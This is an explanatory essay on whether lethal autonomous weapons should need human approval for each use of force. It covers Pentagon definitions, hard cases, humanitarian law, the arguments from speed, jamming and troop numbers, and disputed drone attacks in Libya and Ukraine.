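# Requiring human approval for lethal autonomous weapons, and the pressure to shoot first

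## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, while campaigners call them killer robots. Since 1980, American warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Better sensors and software have since widened the range of things a machine can recognise and attack. Governments have discussed how to respond since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum that works by consensus. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

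A less sweeping proposal is an approval requirement, under which a person must authorise each use of force before it happens. Militaries worry that a weapon may fire too late if it has to wait for approval, and that it cannot receive approval at all if the enemy has jammed its radio link. How serious these worries are depends on what counts as approval, which the usual phrase, "a human in the loop", leaves vague.

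The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 study for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Writers on weapons later added a third position, "on the loop", for a person who supervises a process that runs by itself.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an enemy tank is parked at the edge of a wood. A sensor detects a warm object, and a person or software identifies it as a tank and not a tractor. The next steps are to select this tank as the target, approve the attack, and fire. Afterwards somebody assesses the damage and considers whether to strike again. Software can do any of this work except approve in a person's place, and the three arrangements differ in how much of it they leave to software.

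| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person, perhaps from a machine's proposals | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Person | No approval of the single attack, but a person can veto it | No approval of the single attack, and no veto |
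| Fire | Person or machine, after approval | Machine, unless the person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Machine or person | A person watches and can halt further attacks | Machine, or people afterwards |

The arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire, because it needs the person's approval. With a human on the loop, it fires unless the person intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody can stop an individual attack, although somebody activated the weapon and decided where to send it.

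A supervisor's veto is useful only if there is enough time to use it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. Its commander can switch it off, but the entry classes the gun as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's.

### The Pentagon's definitions

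Most of the debate uses some variant of the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new text omitted the word "human" before "operator", but this changed little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

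An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon, also described as having a human on the loop, lets its operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An off switch alone doesn't meet this definition, because the operator must be able to use it in time. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. This is what is meant by a human in the loop.

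Other writers use the same words differently. The Congressional Research Service equates autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones, whereas the Pentagon's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous. *Warfare* departs further from the Pentagon's usage by calling on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, a term the Pentagon keeps for weapons whose targets a person has selected.

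None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. They depend on whether a person chose the target, so a simple gun with a radar can be autonomous, while a missile with superb image recognition is semi-autonomous if a pilot picked the aircraft it is chasing. This test can be applied to any machine of any age, whereas a test of sophistication has no natural threshold and machines become more sophisticated every year. Britain tried defining autonomy by sophistication, but a rule built on its definition would have applied to almost no weapons. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* cites the 2011 definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which required a system to understand "higher level intent and direction", and objects that this seems to call for something close to a self-aware machine.

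The drawback of the American approach is its breadth. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a definition based on selecting and engaging targets covers ordinary equipment that armed forces have used for decades. Under this definition, a proposal to ban autonomous weapons, read literally, would ban a good deal of existing missile defence.

### Five hard cases

A pilot locks a fire-and-forget missile on to an enemy aircraft, launches it and turns away. The missile steers itself, and the pilot cannot call it back. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target and the automation only guides the missile there. A human can therefore be in the loop without being able to stop the weapon after launch. The operator of a supervised autonomous gun can halt it, so in that one respect the gun is under tighter control than the missile.

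Suppose an operator marks a truck on a drone's screen, and jamming cuts the video link for the last kilometre. If the drone locks on to that truck and carries on to it, it is still semi-autonomous. For homing munitions that lock on only after launch, the Directive relies on crews' tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. If the drone instead loses the truck and attacks the next one it recognises, its classification depends on what it was *intended* to engage. It is an autonomous weapon if its designers meant it to do that, and a semi-autonomous weapon that has failed if they did not.

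A landmine explodes when a foot or a wheel sets it off, and nobody chooses the victim at that moment. The human is about as far out of the loop as possible, even though the mine has no intelligence. Whether a mine "selects" its target is arguable, because the Pentagon defines target selection as identifying a target, and a pressure plate doesn't identify anything. The Directive doesn't cover mines, so it leaves this question open.

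A loitering munition circles until it finds something to strike. If an operator sends one to attack any radar in an area, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a kind of target and a place but no specific target or target group. Under the glossary's definition, a specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of target, or even a single model of tank, does not qualify. The same munition with the same software would count as semi-autonomous if reconnaissance had found one radar battery in the area and the operator had sent the munition against that battery, with procedures to keep other radars out of its seeker's view.

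If software proposes 100 targets, an officer approves the whole list at once, and aircraft bomb them, a human is in the loop according to the wording of the definition. The software is a decision-support system, meaning that it proposes or ranks targets but does not itself fire. The Directive allows software to identify, cue and prioritise targets as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. But if the officer spent ten minutes on the list, each target got an average of six seconds, and the definition sets no minimum time. One of DiNapoli's main complaints about the whole vocabulary is that it contains no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement.

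This last case has prompted calls to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argue in the center's *Defining Autonomy* that "autonomous weapon" should cover targeting software as well as the munition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over rewriting them. Bondar and Mande's wording would cover software that directs strikes with no operator involved, but not the case of the officer with the list, because a person does intervene there, however briefly.

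### What exactly does the person approve?

The cases differ mostly in what the person approved. The pilot approved an attack on one aircraft. An operator who sends a weapon against a known column of tanks approves an attack on a group. The crew with the radar-hunting munition approved an area, a period of time, and a description of what to attack within them. The Directive also allows for this broad kind of approval. It requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must break off or obtain further input from an operator.

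People disagree about whether broad approval leaves a human in the loop. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive, imagines a commander authorising an uncrewed aircraft to hunt enemy bombers on a given mission. The aircraft launches missiles at bombers as it identifies them. Horowitz argues that the commander's order supplies the human judgment and that the commander is responsible for the result. But according to DiNapoli, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli compares the disagreement to one about whether a driver using cruise control is in the loop. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping the car's speed.

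Horowitz's aircraft fails a strict approval requirement, because its commander approved a mission that may contain several attacks nobody authorised individually. How much that matters depends on what can change between approval and impact. Perhaps very little can change in an hour over open sea, but in a day over a town, civilians can move in and out and soldiers can surrender. Horowitz says that autonomy is easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is.

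### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment

Many states and campaigners want the rule to require *meaningful human control*, which means the person must understand the weapon and the situation well enough, have enough time, and have real power to decide on the attack. Just pressing a button when prompted would not count. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, focus their concern on the weapon's "critical functions", which are identifying and selecting targets and applying force to them.

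American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to a Congressional Research Service primer, this applies to people's decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The primer also quotes the official reason for the word "appropriate", which is that no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, describes the key issue as whether machines help commanders and operators carry out their intentions. On that view, a machine that reliably does what its commander intended meets the main concern, regardless of whether a person or the machine picked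 the individual target.

The words "human in the loop" do not appear in the Directive, and Horowitz says the omission was intentional. He adds that the United States has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive.

In the hard cases, the same use of a weapon can meet one standard and fail another. The radar-hunting munition does not meet an approval requirement, but it could satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment" if its commander understood it and chose the area well. The officer with 100 targets meets an approval requirement but could easily fail the test of meaningful human control.

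Neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" is a precise term. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called "meaningful" too vague and too contentious to negotiate over and proposed "mindful" instead, which seems hardly more precise. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and in practice the government that fields the weapon decides what it means. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the two camps are closer than they look because he believes the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control, though in a disjointed form.

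### The law that applies either way

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, whatever the weapon. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states its basic rules more fully than any other treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of the three rules below as binding customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time,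 so a bridge can be a lawful target one week and not the next. Distinction therefore requires judging the circumstances as well as recognising objects such as tanks.

The rule of *proportionality* prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, a bombing that could be lawful against a tank in an empty field may be unlawful if the tank is beside a full school. The attacker has to predict both the harm and the advantage, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

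Under the rule of precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. That duty presupposes someone who can notice the change and act on it. This has little practical effect for a missile that flies for thirty seconds, but it matters for a munition that circles for six hours.

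None of the three rules says in so many words that a person must approve each shot.

### Two ways of shooting first

"Shooting first" can mean firing sooner in an engagement that has already begun. An operator normally controls the Phalanx gun on American warships directly, Horowitz explains, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, argued for faster decisions more generally before a Senate committee in 2020. In testimony that DiNapoli quotes, he asked for humans on the loop instead of in it, so that decisions could come at "the speed of relevance".

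Shooting first can also mean starting the war. A pre-emptive strike is an attack a government orders because it believes the other side is about to attack. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side would gain by attacking first, even if war seems likely. Political leaders and senior commanders decide whether to strike first, and they may have hours or days to do so, while a gun crew has seconds to decide whether to fire.

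A weapon can fire quickly without giving anyone a reason to start a war. A ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles in automatic mode gains its owner nothing until somebody launches a missile at the ship. By contrast, slow bombers under complete human control can make an early attack very tempting if they could catch the enemy's air force on the ground.

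## Which weapons already fire without waiting for a person, and why?

The weapons known to fire without waiting for approval mostly shoot at incoming missiles and rockets, or at radars. Since 2020 there have also been reports of drones that found and attacked targets by themselves on a battlefield or in a city. In each case, the evidence that the drone chose the target is disputed or comes from one side.

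Besides the fear of firing too late and the threat of jamming, militaries have two main reasons for not waiting for a person. An army may have more weapons than people to supervise them, and a soldier who has to operate a weapon from beside it may be killed.

### Speed

In the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, software compares the speed and course of each object on the gun's own radar with preset criteria, and the gun fires if the object meets them. Patriot, a land-based air-defence system whose batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, lets its crew either authorise each launch or have the system launch unless they stop it. In both cases the crew makes its main decision early, when it picks the mode and settings. These modes are publicly known, but how often crews use them in combat, and with what settings, is mostly secret.

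Tank crews have even less time. Israel's Trophy, Russia's Arena and Germany's AMAP-ADS detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire something at it just before it hits. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds. A person needs about half that time just to react to a flash of light, so nobody could approve the defensive shot in time.

Ships are a closer call. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 14 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres per second, which gives the ship 20 seconds. The other numbers here are invented, but they are of a plausible size:

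- The radar and its software need 3 seconds to establish a track and 3 more to identify the object as hostile.
- The ship's interceptor also averages 700 metres per second, so it meets the missile halfway between the ship and wherever the missile was at launch.
- The ship needs 2 seconds after a miss to notice it and launch again.
- The interceptor can't hit anything closer than 1 kilometre.

The table compares a ship that needs no approval to fire with one where a person takes 6 seconds to approve the first shot, and that approval also covers a second.

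| Event | No approval | Approval takes 6 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track and identification complete | 6 s, missile at 9.8 km | 6 s, missile at 9.8 km |
| First interceptor launched | 6 s, missile at 9.8 km | 12 s, missile at 5.6 km |
| First interceptor meets missile | 13 s, at 4.9 km | 16 s, at 2.8 km |
| Second launch, if the first missed | 15 s, missile at 3.5 km | 18 s, missile at 1.4 km |
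| Second interceptor meets missile | 17.5 s, at 1.75 km | 19 s, at 0.7 km, which is too close |

Waiting for the person therefore leaves the ship time for one shot, but not a second. We can also calculate how long the person could take. For one shot, the missile must be at least 2 kilometres away at launch, so that the interceptor meets it at 1 kilometre. The missile is 2 kilometres away about 17 seconds after detection, which leaves the person 11 seconds. For two shots, the missile must be at least 6.8 kilometres away at the first launch. The first interceptor meets it at 3.4 kilometres, it travels another 1.4 kilometres before the second launch, and the second interceptor meets it at 1 kilometre. That leaves the person about 4 seconds. If four missiles arrive together and one person has to consider each in turn, those 4 seconds allow one second per missile.

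The result depends heavily on how early the missile is detected. If an aircraft overhead detects it at 28 kilometres, the ship gains 20 seconds, all of which can go to the person, who then has 24 seconds instead of 4. A missile twice as fast would cancel that gain. The argument from speed can therefore get stronger or weaker as sensors and threats change.

The argument for skipping human approval is strongest when a ship is defending itself against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The enemy has already attacked and set the deadline, and the machine can fairly easily tell the missile from anything innocent because no airliner in service flies that fast. In a planned attack on people, the attacker usually chooses the time, so officers who have watched a house for a day can take another minute. There are exceptions, such as a mobile rocket launcher that will drive off in a few minutes,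 but waiting then usually means a missed opportunity, whereas waiting on the ship may mean the crew drowns. A missed opportunity can also lead to deaths, since the launcher may fire at somebody tomorrow. It still seems a much weaker reason for skipping approval, especially as the target is harder to identify.

### Jamming

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their drones just before impact. Jammers tend to be near likely targets, and a diving drone can lose its line of sight to the pilot's antenna. The usual remedy is *terminal guidance*, onboard software that tracks the object the pilot has marked and keeps steering the drone towards it if the link fails.

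Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones can finish an attack on their own after losing signal. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of the interview, adds that the number is growing. "Many" is an insider's impression, not a count, but there is currently little better public evidence.

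Larger and more precise figures have been published for drones in general. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports the figure in its title from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) attributes around 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones. Both figures include drones that a person steers all the way to the target, so neither shows how many attacks a machine finished.

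In the arrangement Zhluktenko describes, a person still finds the target and decides to attack it. The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works this way. Ukraine's defence ministry has promoted the LITAVR, a drone from the company F-Drones, saying its guidance system "identifies the target" and steers the drone to it. That could mean the drone recognises an object its operator has marked, or that it finds its own target.

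Accounts of the Hornet, a longer-range drone from the company Perennial Autonomy, differ on how much it does without its operator. According to Dnes.bg, the operator controls the Hornet through a Starlink satellite terminal, and if a steep dive breaks the connection, target lock completes the attack. But Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relayed a BBC report in which Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them on to Russian military targets as they find them. Both accounts could be true if the software finds a target and an operator approves the attack over Starlink, or if crews use the drone differently on different missions. Brown's description omits whether anyone approves the attacks, so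 it is unclear whether the accounts conflict.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, people chose the targets well before the attack. Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to places near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned routes and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. The planners knew which bases they were attacking and what was on the runways, and civilians are seldom near parked bombers.

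Jamming is a stronger justification for letting a drone strike without a link when an operator has already chosen the target. If an operator marks a truck and loses the link with a kilometre to go, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour arrives 36 seconds later. A bus could pull up beside the truck in that time, but what the operator knew is still mostly true, and the drone is carrying out a person's decision. A drone that flies 160 kilometres at the same speed before it looks for a target arrives after more than an hour and a half, and the operator never saw the target. Nobody has decided to attack that particular target, and jamming only explains why it would be difficult to ask someone.

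There are other ways to deal with jamming. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. A designer can also program a drone to break off if it loses contact before anyone has approved a target. This wastes the drone and may waste an opportunity to attack. That loss is serious for an army that is short of drones or whose enemy jams every attack, but the army can still choose to accept it rather than let drones attack without approval.

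Ukraine officially bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but officials have been discussing a looser rule with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The ban's wording seems to allow autonomous attacks on vehicles, even though most vehicles have a driver. In September 2026 Fedorov called for an "Army of Robots", which a headline on the defence news site C4ISRNET compared to the Manhattan Project. He had left the ministry by then, so his campaign shows what some influential Ukrainians want but doesn't commit the government to anything.

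Russian engineers have responded to Ukrainian jamming in the same way. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* relays Ukrainian officials' accounts of two designs, the V2U and the MS001. Both carry a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots. The V2U compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, so it can navigate without satellites, and the Ukrainians believe it can also select targets. Navigation and target selection are easy to confuse in news reports. A drone that finds its own way to coordinates a person entered is no more autonomous in choosing targets than an old cruise missile. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, wrote that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that *some* Russian designs can find,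 select and strike targets without an operator.

### Three disputed attacks

A News, a Turkish news channel, points out that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in an attack. An attack drone usually destroys itself, and its wreckage may look the same whether or not a person picked the target. Three cases have attracted the most attention.

The oldest reported case is from Libya, where forces of the UN-recognised government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. In March 2021, the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, among the lethal autonomous weapons that hunted those troops down. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Many newspapers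 took this to mean that a robot had killed a person on its own for the first time. But the panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and its description could mean either that the drones attacked without a connection to an operator in Libya or only that they were able to. STM, the drone's maker, had advertised its autonomous features but later insisted that an operator has to choose the target. No outsider has seen flight records that would settle how the drones were used.

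The next case comes only from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described a 2024 test to New Scientist. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the New Scientist article to 10 June 2026. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software was supposed to find and attack any target in a set area. According to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, a Ukrainian summary, crews then sent human-piloted drones to check the result and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers.

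That evidence is thin. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss site watson, notes that Kokhanovskyi was not present, that outsiders can't check the claim and that the army did not comment. Dead soldiers at the front could have been killed by something else. A Ukrainian commander also said that his crews use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Both men may be right, since Kokhanovskyi was describing a test. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), responsibility is harder to trace once software selects and attacks targets. In this case even the basic facts are hard to establish, because no person was watching when the drones attacked.

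The third case has the best physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, gives Ukraine's account of what happened. Operators sent the drone to the station, but on the last stretch it selected its own target, probably propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. It failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached them.

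Proto Thema's *Επεξεργαστές της Nvidia έφεραν τα ρωσικά drones που σκότωσαν τρεις Ουκρανούς*, a Greek account of the same investigation, adds that the drone flew with about five others, and that they all had cameras but emitted no radio signals and had no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also read unencrypted data from a computer module, which included images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

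The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off after launch, but the same is true of a fire-and-forget missile. The evidence that the drone chose a target comes from the list of objects in its code. The newspaper got all of this evidence from Ukrainian officials, experts and investigators, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but that doesn't establish what the software did.

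Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Even if every finding is accurate, whether a human was in the loop depends on what the target was. If it was the petrol station, people selected it and the drone only looked for the best place to hit. If it was a propane tank, the drone selected it from a general class of objects. Either way, the software apparently could not detect the three people nearby, and its operators could not alert it.

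### Numbers

A pilot who steers a drone by hand can fly only one at a time. If an army can build drones faster than it can train pilots, the number of pilots limits how many drones it can use. Ukraine, whose army is smaller than Russia's, sees autonomy partly as a way to reduce the number of decisions each operator has to make, and perhaps to let one person run several drones, according to Dnes.bg.

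Most of that saving is possible even if a person approves every attack. Suppose 300 drones each find one target, and a person needs 20 seconds to look at each target and decide. The decisions take 100 minutes in total. If the drones find their targets evenly over an hour, two people can approve every attack, whereas flying all the drones by hand would take 300 pilots. If the drones find all their targets within the same five minutes, approval takes 20 people, which is still far fewer than 300. Flying and searching take up nearly all the labour, and software can do both while a person decides whether to strike.

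The numbers argument is stronger when combined with one of the others. Twenty approvers are no use if the swarm has no radio link, and 20 seconds is too long if the targets are missiles. The calculation also assumes that 20 seconds is enough for a real decision. If a proper review takes five minutes, the concentrated attack needs 300 approvers, and an army would be tempted to shorten the review rather than hire that many people.

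There is little evidence from actual swarms. Israel reportedly used an AI-guided drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, but the public accounts don't establish that the drones attacked without approval. The United States is preparing for larger numbers. US defence chief Pete Hegseth has announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. According to C4ISRNET, it aims to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. The announcement leaves open who will approve the weapons' strikes.

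### The safety of one's own troops

Protecting troops is a good reason to move them away from a weapon, but by itself not much of a reason to take away their decision to fire. A soldier who controls a machine from a bunker is about as safe as one who has no control over it, provided the link works. Protection becomes a good reason to remove the decision when the delay is dangerous, as with a grenade flying at a tank, or when the link itself is dangerous. A drone pilot's transmissions can reveal his location, and a drone that sends and receives nothing avoids that risk.

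The Harpy, a loitering munition, is the clearest example of an offensive weapon that strikes without human approval. Israel Aerospace Industries designed it to destroy air-defence radars, which are dangerous for aircrews to attack because they guide missiles against aircraft. Its operators load the radar signals to look for, and it dives when it detects a match. Radar crews often switch off when they expect an attack, but the Harpy can stay in the air until they switch on again. Hardly anyone disputes that it is autonomous, because its maker openly describes how it works and several countries, including China and India, have bought it. Much less is publicly known about its use in combat.

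A military radar signal is easy to recognise, and civilians seldom produce one. But the Harpy's seeker can't detect whether the radar is in a desert or beside a block of flats, so the people who choose the search area have to determine that beforehand. The same company's later Harop has a camera and a data link that let an operator select the target or abort the attack. This keeps a person in the decision without endangering aircrews, but it relies on a link that an enemy can jam.

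South Korea's SGR-A1 is a sentry gun for the demilitarised zone, the 250-kilometre strip along the border with North Korea. Samsung Techwin and Korea University began developing it with government money in 2003 and had prototypes by 2006. It combines cameras, a heat sensor, a laser rangefinder and a machine gun, and costs about $200,000. A gun like this spares soldiers dangerous, tedious guard duty and helps an army roughly half the size of North Korea's.

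The gun classes anyone in the zone as an enemy, prompts them for a spoken access code and can respond with an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. Outsiders cannot establish who decides to use live fire. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote in 2008 that the gun could fire in a fully automatic mode, but in 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that it could not fire automatically at the people or objects it detects. South Korea keeps the programme secret, including the number of guns deployed. The military case for an automatic mode also looks weak, because a guard in a bunker has plenty of time to look at a screen while someone walks across a border strip, and that person may be trying to defect.

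The newest weapon in this section is Bullfrog, a turret that uses cameras and AI to aim an existing machine gun. On 20 July 2026 its maker, the Texas company Allen Control Systems, announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen it for defence against drones. The Marines will mount it on a light vehicle. Janes reported that the company had not disclosed the value of the contract, while TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) put it at $6.2 million. The selection is well documented, but the company itself is the source for the claims that Bullfrog destroys drones at a fraction of the cost of even the cheapest interceptors and that the US Army and Navy already use it.

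Sources disagree about whether Bullfrog needs a person to fire it. Mathews (2025) wrote in Fortune that the software identifies and aims at drones so that a human can shoot them down. The company has since given a similar account, reported by TechSpot, in which Bullfrog finds and tracks the target and an operator approves the firing. But Janes calls the system fully autonomous with a human on the loop, and JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites it as a weapon already in the field that doesn't need a person to pull the trigger. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) says that it aims automatically, which is consistent with both accounts.

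If an operator approves every burst, Bullfrog is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, although the company regularly calls it an autonomous weapon. The turret may have settings for both semi-autonomous and autonomous operation. It isn't clear from these accounts which setting the Marines will use.

The choice matters more for some targets than others. A small drone flying at 40 metres per second covers the last 800 metres in 20 seconds, as long as the ship had against its missile, and bullets need only a second or two to reach it. One operator could probably approve fire against a single drone, but not against ten at once. TechSpot also reports that Bullfrog can track people. A person on foot needs about nine minutes to cross those 800 metres, so a marine has time to look and decide if the person is only approaching, but may not if the person is already shooting.

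## Why require a person to approve each use of force?

Few people object when a ship's gun shoots down a missile without waiting for approval, but many more object when the target is a person. Suppose an army sends an armed drone to hunt enemy soldiers along a line of trees. The drone detects a man in enemy uniform walking into the open, with a rifle in one hand and the other hand raised. He may be surrendering, or he may be waving to a friend. The army can lawfully kill him unless he is surrendering.

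The four main arguments for leaving this decision to a person concern the law, responsibility for the man's death, his dignity, and the danger that every drone with the same software will make the same mistake. Some support requiring approval of every strike, others support only a looser kind of human control, and the dignity argument points towards a ban on weapons that target people.

### Judging the man in front of the drone

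The legal argument runs as follows:

1. Before and during each attack, the attacker must judge whether the target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether to call the attack off.
2. Machines cannot make these judgments.
3. A person must therefore make them for each attack.

The first premise is well founded. Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also protects a soldier whom the attacker should have recognised as surrendering, so failing to notice is not always an excuse. Whether a raised hand is clear enough depends on how the soldier is holding his rifle, whether his comrades are still shooting, and what happened in the preceding minutes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report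 for the UN Human Rights Council that it would be difficult for robots to establish whether soldiers are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

If the man has no uniform, the attacker must instead work out whether he is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) describes the Red Cross's three tests for this. The man's act must be likely to cause serious enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and he must intend it to support one side against the other. A farmer who fires at looters fails the third test, because he is defending himself. An attacker can't apply that test without some idea of why the man is carrying a rifle. Asaro contrasts this kind of judgment with chess, which computers mastered because its rules leave nothing to interpret.

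Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disputes the second premise in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argues that robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, though he doesn't claim they will obey it perfectly. His best reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A frightened soldier thirty metres from the man may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A drone can wait until the man fires, and if he does, the army loses only a drone. Heyns accepted this point and repeated another writer's phrase that robots "can shoot second".

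Arkin's other reasons are that robots will have better sensors, feel no anger, combine information from many sources faster than people can, and perhaps report crimes by the soldiers around them. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, apparently partly because of this tendency.

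He supports the comparison with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, but this meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone without need, so it is not a rate of unlawful shootings. 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. This is a low standard for a machine to beat, but the survey did not cover how robots behave.

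In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concedes that recognising people who are out of the fight is one of several "profound technological challenges". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards, and he envisaged using them only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers. Arkin and his critics therefore agreed about how machines of the time would handle the man with the raised hand, but disagreed about future ones.

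Any argument based on what machines can't do could weaken as they improve. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this objection to bans based on the current state of technology. Image software can already readily detect a man's raised arm. Inferring what he means by it is harder, but people also get this wrong, and nothing obviously prevents a machine from making fewer mistakes.

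The American government has argued that automation already protects civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, lists five ways in which it can:

- Mines and shells can disarm or destroy themselves once they have served their purpose.
- Software can search hours of surveillance video for civilians whom commanders would otherwise have missed.
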